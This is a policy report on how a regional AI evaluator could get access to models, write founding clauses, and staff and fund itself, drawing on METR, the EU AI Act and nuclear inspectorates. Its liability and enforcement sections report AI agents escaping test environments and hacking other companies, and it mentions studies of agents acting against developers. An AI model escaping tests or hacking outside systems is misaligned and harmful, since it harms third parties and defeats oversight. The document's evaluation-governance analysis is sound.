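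If mutual inspection is postponed, it may never happen, because members that already have a convenient laboratory may see no reason to let their rivals in. Bachelin Sena's minerals agency would have a regular review clause, and an AI agreement could use one to set a date for deciding on mutual inspection. The first inspections could be limited to declared data centres, where inspectors would have equipment to count.

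## Getting access to models built outside the region

Euratom's inspectors can get a court order if a nuclear plant refuses them entry, because the plant is in a member state. An evaluator in Jakarta has no equivalent court to turn to if it wants to test a model running on servers in Virginia. It has to persuade or pressure the developer, or test a model that the developer has already released openly. The difficulty depends on how much access the evaluator needs, which is often less than people assume.

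### Four levels of access

| Access | What the evaluator can establish | What it still cannot tell | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What customers can get the product to do, in any language | Whether a refusal hides an ability | Nothing it does not already sell |
| Interface with safeguards removed | The least the model can do | How the developer trained it, and what unreleased models can do | An unfiltered model that a thief could misuse |
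| Internal records and staff | Whether the developer's public claims match its private evidence | Whatever the developer leaves out of the records | Training methods, computing budgets and plans |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and how easily someone could retrain it to be dangerous | How the developer made it, and how the hosted product behaves | The product itself |

*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that a thorough evaluation may need more than API access. It distinguishes "black-box" access, where the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, from "white-box" access, where the evaluator can also study the model's inner workings. The version of the model also matters. Tuning, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to refuse some requests, may hide abilities that an evaluator could see in the earlier version.

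Evaluators who have downloaded a model's weights still need the other kinds of access, because they can run the model many times without learning what the developer left out of the training data or what its staff were worried about.

An evaluator should decide what access to request based on what it wants to know. The public interface is enough to find out whether a chatbot's filter misses scams written in Khmer. Measuring the model's knowledge of pathogens requires a version without the filter, and checking whether a developer follows its own safety policy requires internal records. A regional evaluator that focuses on local languages and local fraud can do most of its work without asking for anything the developer would strongly want to protect.

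### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, invited in METR, a non-profit from Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI. METR described its access to the company's internal data as "unprecedented", according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to its study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the company's own use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff time comes to about 28 weeks of work for one person. Most regional evaluators could staff a study of that size, so the hard part would be getting a developer to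 invite them.

METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence is public. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

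METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the redacted material includes an analysis of what might slow Anthropic down. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it, which let it at least publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

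METR's access gave the public information it could not have got otherwise. In August, Anthropic had said in a published risk report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. The company's best estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR read both versions and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

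Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September against relying on verdicts published without most of their evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence and not only an expert's opinion of it. This seems right. The IAEA can keep a plant's figures confidential because nobody disputes how to weigh uranium, whereas METR had to interpret ambiguous data, and its own staff disagreed about some of it. METR reached an independent conclusion, but a government that reads the published report has to take much of it on trust.

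Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is much harsher and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argues that METR is too small, that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. METR itself had disclosed the ties. Gyges wrote two months before the assessment came out. METR's later publication of a finding that was awkward for Anthropic is some evidence against Gyges's conclusion, but it does not address Anthropic's ability to withdraw access.

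Redactions are not always this heavy. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw step-by-step reasoning, for a study of whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that, except where it states otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Developers are probably more secretive about how fast their research is moving than about how their models misbehave, because competitors can benefit from knowing the speed of the research.

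### Asking the developer

A few governments already test models before release under voluntary agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to an article from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that these were renegotiated versions of deals from Joe Biden's presidency.

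The British institute cannot compel developers to cooperate, but they work with it partly because it is useful to them. It hired researchers from leading laboratories and can draw on national security information that companies lack. Before the release of GPT-5, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. When Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body allowed to test it, and it published an evaluation within a week.

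A new evaluator in Southeast Asia or Latin America could not offer a developer that kind of expertise, but it could offer testers who know how local criminals work and speak languages the developer's staff do not. This might be enough to get an interface with the safeguards removed, but it is unlikely to get access to the next model like Mythos. A developer can also end a voluntary agreement after an unwelcome report.

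The United States has also asked developers to bring in outsiders themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the terms). It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to these:

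| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | An outside auditor |
| December 2026 | A public timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | A review of compliance by an independent board committee (an aim only) |

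The auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. None of these promises requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or share them with another government. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but even a binding version would presumably serve American regulators first.

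The choice of auditor will matter a good deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially. An auditing firm that hopes the developer will hire it again may find the second condition difficult to meet. METR avoids this problem by taking no payment, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. A regional evaluator can still use the auditors' work by asking each developer for its auditor's report, including the terms of the auditor's engagement.

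### What the EU can demand

The European Union can legally require developers to give it access to their models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as GPT-6 or Claude. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the Commission's powers. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order the developer to correct a problem (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). The law applies to foreign companies that supply the European market, even if their servers are outside Europe.

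The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × turnover and €15 million

The percentage sets the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also keep a model off the market. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

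So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mills (2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30 in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, but dates the requests to 1 September.

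In a series of accidents, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The AI Office began questioning both companies, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first real test of the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers doubt the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month. Four months is too short to judge the system, but developers do answer the Commission's letters, which most governments could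 not count on.

### Could a smaller market do the same?

Any state can write a law that applies to whoever sells AI to its people. The difficulty is that a developer can stop selling. Roughly, it will stay if:

profit from the region > cost of giving access + cost of setting a precedent

The last term, the cost of setting a precedent, causes the most trouble. Suppose a developer makes $30 million a year in a region and would have to spend $5 million to satisfy the region's evaluator. On those figures alone, it should agree. But if it expects ten other regions to then demand the same, the total cost is about $55 million, and it may refuse the first region to deter the others. The EU is rich enough that developers will usually accept the precedent. ASEAN has more people than the EU but far less money to spend on AI, so developers have less reason to accept it there.

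A region with a smaller market can make its requests easier for developers to accept by asking for what they already give others. For example, it could ask for copies of the documents they send to the European Commission, which would set no new precedent and take almost no extra work to prepare. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and any region could do the same without developers' consent.

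A region should be careful about copying the thresholds in the AI Act. The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Gomes objects that smaller models, which people can run and alter on ordinary computers, may escape them. Removing a model's safeguards also takes too little computation to count as a significant modification under the Act. A region that mostly uses small models could instead base its rules on use, and require an evaluation of any model that a hospital or tax office relies on, whatever its size.

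Members can start more gently with purchasing conditions, which limit their ministries to buying models that the evaluator has tested. A developer that refuses testing loses these government customers but can still sell to everyone else. The conditions have to cover resellers, since many ministries buy AI as a hidden part of other software. They also need an exception for emergencies, because otherwise a ministry with an urgent problem will break the agreement.

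If these approaches fail, the evaluator can use other people's results. The British institute has evaluated more than 30 models and publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The United States has run a classified testing process since June 2026, which is less useful to outsiders. Even a friendly institute may be unable to share everything it knows, because it received some of the information in confidence and its legal powers differ from those of its partners. A regional evaluator should therefore ask developers in advance to let institutes share their results with it.

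### Models that need no permission

Evaluators can test an open-weight model without negotiating access with its developer. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. A month later, the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

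Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

A regional evaluator could check the 81% figure itself, but not the 90.5%, which describes a version that Moonshot has presumably kept in-house. Without that second number, nobody outside the company can tell how much the removal achieved. The evaluator would learn more by training its copy on publicly available hacking guides and measuring how quickly the score rises. Safety training is easy to undo, but knowledge that was never in the training data ought to be harder to put back, and measuring how much harder would give the rest of the world new information.

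The hardware is affordable. The memory a model needs is about:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the evaluator would need at least 13 of them, or in practice two standard servers with eight chips each. Retraining the whole model takes more chips, but methods that adjust only a small part of it need fewer than full retraining does.

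Open weights limit what a regulator can do about a dangerous model. If the evaluator finds that Kimi is dangerous, Moonshot cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, so the evaluator can only warn people and help them prepare. The evaluator also had just 12 days to test the model between its release and the publication of its weights, and during that time it could have tested only the version on Moonshot's servers.

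Open-weight models also help in negotiations over closed ones. If an American developer refuses to give the evaluator access, a health ministry can threaten to switch to an open model. That threat is credible only if somebody has already tested the open model in the local language, so testing open models is probably the best way for a new evaluator to begin.

### Would more evaluators mean more leaks?

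Developers can reasonably object that every evaluator is another place where secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used it to run up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information but regards both incidents as near misses. A new, less experienced evaluator would probably do worse.

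The objection works better against many national institutes than against one regional body. If each of n institutes has an independent chance p of a serious leak in a given year, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If eleven institutes each have a 2% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 20%. A single shared evaluator would be a more attractive target, but even if that tripled its risk to 6%, the developer would be better off. This advantage disappears if the evaluator sends its files to eleven capitals, so they have to stay in one place.

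Evaluators can also reduce what there is to steal. An interface to a model without safeguards exposes far less than a copy of the weights, and the developer can switch it off. For more sensitive access, staff can work on the developer's premises or in a secure test environment. These measures don't eliminate the risk, and a developer would be justified in refusing to give its weights to an evaluator that is in its first year of operation.

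### Clauses for a founding agreement

The members have to settle most of this before the first evaluation, because a rule that somebody invents during a dispute will look like an attempt to win it. The access clause could rely on purchasing power:

> Public bodies in each member state may buy or renew the use of a general-purpose AI model only if its developer gives the Evaluator an interface for switching off the model's safeguards. A developer may end this access on six months' notice, but not during an evaluation. A member state may suspend this rule for up to 90 days in an emergency and shall tell the other members why.

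The notice period addresses Gyges's complaint that developers can revoke access at will. The clause is unnecessary for open-weight models, but the agreement should state that the Evaluator may test them without anyone's consent.

Confidentiality has to bind the members as well as the staff. ABACC's inspectors may not take orders from their own governments during a mission, and an AI evaluator needs a similar rule about information:

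> The Evaluator shall keep a developer's confidential information only on premises that the Evaluator or the developer controls. Staff shall not give it to any government, including their own, and no member shall ask them to. This duty continues for ten years after they leave.

The rule on publication should give the evaluator the final say over its own test results:

> A developer or member may, within 30 days of receiving a draft, ask the Evaluator to remove details that would reveal a trade secret or help someone cause serious harm. The Evaluator shall decide whether to remove them. If it does, it shall publicly describe what it removed and state who asked and whether its conclusions depend on the removed details.

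This goes further than METR's terms, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Developers will probably insist on the same right over their internal records. The members should concede it if they can't see those records otherwise, but not for results that the Evaluator produced itself through an interface. An earlier arrangement between METR and Anthropic is also worth copying. METR (2026) received the full text of Anthropic's report on whether its Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work, and then judged the company's redactions against four criteria.

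Liability looked like a formality until agents escaped from tests at two of the world's most experienced developers. The members now have to decide who pays if an agent escapes from one of their own tests. After those incidents, METR searched its past evaluations and, on a first pass, found no sign that an agent had hacked anyone. A developer might also sue over a wrong result, and a patient might sue because a hospital relied on one.

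> A published result does not guarantee safety, and the developer remains responsible for its model. The Evaluator shall pay for damage that its negligence causes, including damage from a leak or an AI agent that escapes during a test, up to a limit that the members review every two years. Members shall share this cost in proportion to their contributions.

The last clause, on dangerous results, is the hardest to write when members are rivals. Suppose a test shows that a model can break into the software that runs Thailand's power grid. If the evaluator gives every member the details, Cambodia learns how to attack the grid. If it tells only Thailand, Cambodia will wonder what else Thailand has been told, and whether Thailand is using the same method on Cambodian systems.

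> The Evaluator shall give all members its overall findings at the same time. One approved official from each member may read the supporting evidence on the Evaluator's premises but may not copy it. No member may see working attack code, laboratory instructions for a weapon, or a method of defeating a safeguard. The Evaluator shall send these only to those who can fix the problem, and shall tell all members that it has done so.

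Under this clause, the details would go to the company that makes the grid's software, and both governments would learn only that the evaluator had sent a warning. Thailand might object that it has a right to know about a threat to its own grid, but it could ask the software company, which is free to answer. The testers who found the weakness will still know about it when they go home, and the clause can do little about that.

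## Staffing and funding a regional evaluator

A regional evaluator could employ all its testers permanently, as Euratom does with its inspectors, to limit how many people take confidential information back to other employers. ABACC borrows its inspectors from other employers, which costs less and gives a small agency access to experts in many fields. An evaluator for a region with few AI specialists will probably need both permanent and borrowed testers.

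### Borrowed and permanent inspectors

In 2024, ABACC's secretariat had 12 officers and 11 administrative and support staff. Another 100 people were on its list of inspectors (98 for 2025), but ABACC called in only 55 of them that year, 28 from Argentina and 27 from Brazil. The inspectors are senior technical staff of nuclear companies and regulators, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2021* (2022), and count as the agency's employees only during a mission.

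Euratom's inspectors are permanent EU officials. In 2017 there were more than 130 of them, from many countries. Each held a security clearance and accreditation in every member state, and nearly 60% had more than 15 years' experience in the job.

| | ABACC (2024) | Euratom (2016–17) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 12 officers and 11 support staff | More than 130 inspectors, plus other staff |
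| Borrowed inspectors | 100 listed, 55 called in | None |
| Sites | 75 | About 700, plus 1,500 holders of small amounts |
| Inspections | 112 | 1,167 |
| Share unannounced | 15% | Almost 10% |
| Laboratories | National laboratories in both countries | Its own, at two large plants |

ABACC's 889 inspector-days in 2020 sound like the work of a large organisation. The figure covers preparation and follow-up as well as time at the plants, as ABACC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) explains . If a full-time employee works about 200 days a year, then:

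889 ÷ 200 ≈ 4.4 full-time people

The 1,136 days in 2021 are equivalent to 5.7 people. The closest figure for 2024 is probably the roughly 1,200 days on which inspectors were available, which is equivalent to six people.

Six people's work divided among 55 inspectors is about 22 days each per year, or one working month, and most employers can spare someone for that long. The Argentines, who inspect the busier Brazilian plants, averaged about 27 days, and the Brazilians about 16.

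ABACC could hire six full-time inspectors instead and spend less on training. But six people would struggle to cover enrichment, reactors and fuel manufacture in two countries, and could not have handled a busy period like the 2024 fuel transfer at Angra 2. A long list lets ABACC call in more people when it needs them and stop paying for them afterwards.

The borrowed inspectors depend on a permanent headquarters with nearly four times as many full-time-equivalent staff. Its staff plan the visits, maintain the cameras and analyse the results. A region that set up a similar list of inspectors would also need to pay for an office to organise their work.

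Dunlap (2022) puts ABACC's budget at about $5 million a year, split equally between Brazil and Argentina. If the budget was the same in 2024, each of that year's 173 inspections and design visits cost about $29,000, including overheads. That excludes whatever the inspectors' regular employers lost while they were away. Euratom's inspectors alone would cost €13 million a year, assuming €100,000 per person.

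Cost per inspection, a measure finance ministries like, can mislead them because it doesn't show how thorough the inspections were. During the pandemic, ABACC carried out 114 inspections in 2020 and 107 in 2021, but its inspectors took only 650 measurements with portable instruments in 2020, compared with 1,545 in 2021. An AI evaluator that reported only how many models it had tested could hide a similar drop in thoroughness.

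### Training people who have other jobs

New ABACC inspectors start with an introductory course. Later courses cover inspection procedures, account auditing, cameras and seals, and the neutron collar, an instrument that fits around a fuel assembly to measure the uranium inside. ABACC holds courses in both countries so that more inspectors can attend, and the IAEA supplies some of the instructors.

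ABACC trained 51 inspectors in four courses and two workshops in 2024, down from 81 inspectors in 2023. Most of the 2024 courses lasted four days. Altogether, the courses took up about 210 working days, or roughly one day of training for every six days of work. This is a lot, but people who inspect for only a month a year need refresher training.

Much of the training is specific to the neighbour's equipment. In August 2025, ABACC taught 12 Brazilians about the camera and sealing systems in Argentine plants, including a laser curtain that detects movement around stored fuel. The agency first ran its general course online in 2021 but still prefers to teach in person. When 10 new Argentine inspectors took the course in October 2026, only some of the lectures were remote.

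An AI evaluator would have to retrain its testers more often than a nuclear inspectorate retrains its inspectors, because AI testing methods change faster than methods for counting uranium. It could hold a week of in-person training each year, which would also let testers from rival countries get to know each other, and run an online practice test every few months. A tester who had missed two practice tests should probably not take part in a real one.

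### Borrowing laboratories

ABACC relies on national laboratories because it can't afford its own. Orpet Peixoto, then one of its directors, told Dunlap that strengthening those laboratories was a key part of the agency's mission. The laboratories take part in comparison exercises run by the IAEA, and a US Department of Energy programme tests their proficiency. These checks give ABACC a chance to discover a laboratory's mistakes before relying on its results.

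Most of Euratom's samples in 2017 went to laboratories at La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain, two sites built to process used nuclear fuel. Analysing highly radioactive samples on site makes sense, but a laboratory inside a plant is hard to move. When Britain left Euratom, the Sellafield laboratory was no longer in Euratom's territory.

AI evaluation involves nothing like a radioactive sample, so an evaluator can borrow computers almost anywhere. A university or national computing centre could run open-weight models at night, when its own researchers need fewer chips. The evaluator could copy the proficiency tests by giving every centre the same model and tasks and comparing their scores with results it already knows. A centre whose scores were too far from those results would have to find out why before doing real evaluations.

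Shared centres may be unavailable when an evaluator needs them, and they are unsuitable for a developer's confidential material. Dias points out that having suitable chips in a country doesn't mean evaluators can use them, and a university with a paper to finish may take its chips back. The evaluator therefore needs at least a few chips that nobody else can use.

### The skills an AI evaluator needs

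Devising and running a new set of tests can take several months or more, according to Dias. Someone has to stay with the work for that long, so the people who build the tests and protect the results should be permanent staff. The evaluator can draw experts it needs only occasionally from a roster of people whose employers have agreed to lend them.

One way to divide 15 permanent staff and a roster of 60 would be:

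| Skill | What these people do | Permanent | Roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test engineering | Write the tasks and the software that runs them | 5 | 10 |
| Statistics | Decide how many trials to run and whether a difference is real | 2 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity | Build practice targets and attack safeguards | 2 | 12 |
| Biology and medicine | Judge whether dangerous or medical advice would work | 1 | 10 |
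| Local languages and crime | Write realistic scams and check translations | 1 | 24 |
| Secure computing | Protect models, test tasks and results | 2 | 0 |
| Management and law | Negotiate access and run the office | 2 | 0 |

The largest group on the roster is the one foreign institutes are least likely to have. Its members don't all need computer science degrees. A police officer who has spent ten years investigating telephone fraud in Manila may write better test scams than an engineer, though an engineer would still need to turn them into a repeatable test.

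Nobody on the roster works in secure computing, because whoever runs the protected computers can see everything on them. Permanent staff with no other employer should do that job.

### Competing with developers for staff

In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, or about $85,000 to $190,000. These salaries were generous for the British civil service, but leading American developers often offered research engineers more than $300,000, not including shares.

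Smaller institutes cannot come close to either. If a permanent tester costs $110,000 a year, including pension and insurance, India's initial $2 million for trust and safety in AI would pay for 18 people for one year and leave almost nothing for computers. Such small budgets are a strong reason for neighbours to share staff, since eight separate national institutes would bid against one another for the same few statisticians.

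A regional evaluator can't match the developers' salaries, but it doesn't always need to. Many good engineers don't want to move to San Francisco, so the evaluator competes for them with local banks, software firms and remote jobs. Its member states could also exempt its salaries from income tax, as states do for many international organisations. At a tax rate of 30%, an untaxed salary of $85,000 is worth as much as a taxed one of about $121,000. The exemption costs the treasuries very little for a staff of 15, although it may annoy civil servants who do similar work and pay tax.

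The roster also gives the evaluator access to people who wouldn't take a pay cut to join it. A university lecturer or bank security specialist, for example, might be glad to do a month of interesting work each year. The evaluator should still expect to lose staff. Hiring a good engineer who leaves for a developer after three years is still worthwhile if someone else knows how to run their tests, so at least two people should be able to run each important test.

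### Lending experts and avoiding conflicts of interest

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organisation and keeps their job open. It can last a few weeks, like an ABACC mission, or a couple of years. Long secondments suit a large member with plenty of specialists, but they could harm a small one. If a country's only experienced AI tester leaves for two years, its ministries lose the person who could explain the evaluator's results to them.

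Even a 20-day loan of a tester can conflict with the needs of the tester's own government. When a developer releases a model that seems unusually dangerous, the government and the evaluator will both want the tester in the same week. ABACC rarely has this problem because it plans most of its inspections a year ahead and needs only about half of the inspectors on its list in any one year.

The founding agreement could let a government recall an expert it has lent at two days' notice, and excuse any member with fewer than three qualified testers from lending one. Such a member could send a trainee instead. The trainee would contribute less at first, but after a few years the country might have three testers. A developer might hire them all, so members may want trainees to promise either to work in their home country for a year or two or to repay part of the cost of their training.

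Borrowed staff also bring their employers' interests. ABACC deals with the most obvious conflict by sending Argentine inspectors only to Brazilian facilities, and vice versa. An AI evaluator has more conflicts to look for, because a tester's regular employer may resell the model, compete with its developer or depend on the developer's research grants. Before each evaluation, testers should therefore declare their income, shares and outside work, and someone other than their own manager should decide whether they can take part.

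Hiring former employees of developers is a harder problem, because most experienced testers have worked for or with a developer. Banning them would leave the evaluator with less capable staff. It could hire them but keep them away from their former employer's models for a year. They should also sell any shares in AI developers. If a company is unlisted and won't let them sell, they should stay away from its models for as long as they hold the shares.

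A cooling-off period makes staff wait before they join a company whose models they have tested. Without one, a tester who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to write a lenient report. A two-year wait would deter many applicants, and most of what a tester knew about a model would be out of date well before it ended. Six months seems long enough for most staff, but the evaluator would have to pay them for it. At an annual cost of $110,000 per employee, that is $55,000 per person, or $165,000 a year if three people left for developers every year.

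### What to leave to AI agents

AI agents can now do much of an evaluator's routine work. They can write test software, build a practice target for hackers, run thousands of trials, search the records for signs of cheating and draft translations. Dias notes that evaluators often use language models to write test questions and score answers. A team testing for bias in Indian languages used one as a judge.

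A judge of this kind needs checking. Suppose an evaluation has 200 tasks and the model attempts each five times, giving 1,000 results. If people rescore 200 of these at random and disagree with the AI judge on 5%, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points

The judge's true error rate is then probably between 2% and 8%. At 15 minutes a result, the check takes one person 50 hours, or a little over a week. Scoring all 1,000 results by hand would take more than six weeks.

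The evaluator must also choose carefully whose agent it uses. An agent that runs on a developer's servers sends the test tasks there, and they could end up in the next model's training data. A model might also score answers from the same developer's other models too generously. It would be safer to do confidential scoring with an open-weight model on the evaluator's own chips, and to use a second judge model from a different developer.

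People still have to decide which dangers are worth testing for and how much risk is acceptable, because those decisions belong to the governments that pay for the evaluator. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people, so they need human volunteers. Native speakers should check whether a translated scam would fool anyone, and biologists should check an AI judge's assessment of a dangerous laboratory plan. Someone must also sign the report and answer for it if it is wrong.

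### A sample budget

The budget below is for an evaluator with 15 permanent staff and a roster of 60, serving an imaginary region of eight states. The prices are assumptions, so a real region should replace them with its own. Each person on the roster works 20 days a year, for a total of 1,200 days, about as many as ABACC's inspectors supplied in 2024.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year (US dollars) |
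|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 15 people at $110,000, including pension and insurance | 1,650,000 |
| Roster | 60 people × 20 days × $400, paid to their employers | 480,000 |
| Travel | 120 trips at $2,000 | 240,000 |
| Computing | 16 H100 chips, rented all year at $3 an hour each | 420,000 |
| Model use | 20 evaluations × 1,000 attempts × $20 | 400,000 |
| Languages | 8 languages at $40,000 for translation and checking | 320,000 |
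| Security | Protected rooms and computers, outside checks | 400,000 |
| Training | 60 people at $4,500 for a week | 270,000 |
| Offices, legal advice, insurance | | 220,000 |
| Contingency | About 9% of the items above | 400,000 |
| **Total** | | **4,800,000** |

The total is close to ABACC's budget. More than half goes to staff, including travel and training, and only 17% goes to computing and model use combined.

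Model use is the hardest cost to predict. The budget assumes $20 per attempt at a task. If the evaluator tests agents that work for many hours and each attempt costs $200, the cost of model use rises from $400,000 to $4 million and the total budget to $8.4 million. Doubling the cost of permanent staff would add much less, bringing the total to $6.45 million. The evaluator should therefore ask developers for free use of their models, which METR accepts, or run long tasks only when a cheaper test has found something worrying.

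Cutting security spending is a poor way for such a small office to save money, even if security looks expensive. Even ABACC, which has no AI models to protect, has recently bought hardware login keys, backup storage and extra protection for inspectors' laptops.

### Dividing the bill

Argentina and Brazil pay equal shares of ABACC's budget, although Brazil's economy is more than three times as large. This suits two rivals that want equal control. Brazil's plants take up most of the inspectors' time, but Argentina has reason to pay half because it gains most from having them inspected.

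Equal shares are harder to justify among eight states of very different sizes. The alternative is to charge by national income:

a state's share = total budget × its national income ÷ the region's national income

The eight imaginary states in the table have a combined income of $2.4 trillion. The last column caps each member's share at 30% of the budget and splits the rest in proportion to income.

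| State | National income (billion dollars) | Equal shares | By income | By income, with a 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | $600,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,440,000 |
| B | 500 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| C | 400 | $600,000 | $800,000 | $960,000 |
| D | 250 | $600,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| E | 150 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $360,000 |
| F | 60 | $600,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 |
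| G | 30 | $600,000 | $60,000 | $72,000 |
| H | 10 | $600,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |

With equal shares, State H pays 100 times as much as State A in proportion to its income, so it would probably decline to join. Charging by income solves this, but State A then pays 42% of the budget and could threaten to stop paying whenever it disliked a result. Limiting State A's share to 30% weakens that threat and raises everyone else's bill by a fifth, which for State H is only $4,000. The limit seems the best of the three options, provided that each state still has one vote.

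Some members will pay late whatever formula sets their contributions. Argentina's nuclear regulator, ARN, needed an extra 1.96 million pesos in 2003 to cover part of what it owed ABACC for 2001 and 2003, and it still owed $227,639 afterwards, according to ARN's *Recursos económicos*. The peso had collapsed in 2002, so the peso cost of each dollar owed had roughly tripled. A reserve can keep the evaluator open when a currency crisis delays a member's payments.

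A reserve of half a year's budget would be $2.4 million. Members could build it up over four years by paying an extra 12.5% a year, and it would cover State A's limited share for 20 months. The agreement also has to set out what happens to a member that doesn't pay. That member could lose its vote on the budget after a year of not paying, but the evaluator should keep sending it warnings about dangerous models, because the member's hospitals and banks will still be using them.

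## Running an evaluation with teams from rival states

A regional evaluator has to produce results that rival governments will believe. When two national teams test the same model, they need to agree on most of the procedure before either has seen a result. If they tested it in private and only compared scores at the end, a gap between the scores would prove little, because honest teams often get different scores by accident.

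Nobody has yet run an evaluation with teams from rival states. The closest evidence comes from joint tests by the Network, the international group of AI safety institutes.

### The Network's joint tests

The Network has published three joint exercises, the third of which had two parts.

| Exercise | Who ran the model | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 on one benchmark | Three public benchmarks |
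| Language test, 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and Australia repeating one language each | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language |
| Agents: fraud and leaked data, 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two, unnamed | 9 | 156 per language |
| Agents: hacking, 2025 | Britain, the European Union, Australia | Two open models, unnamed | Not compared | 119 |

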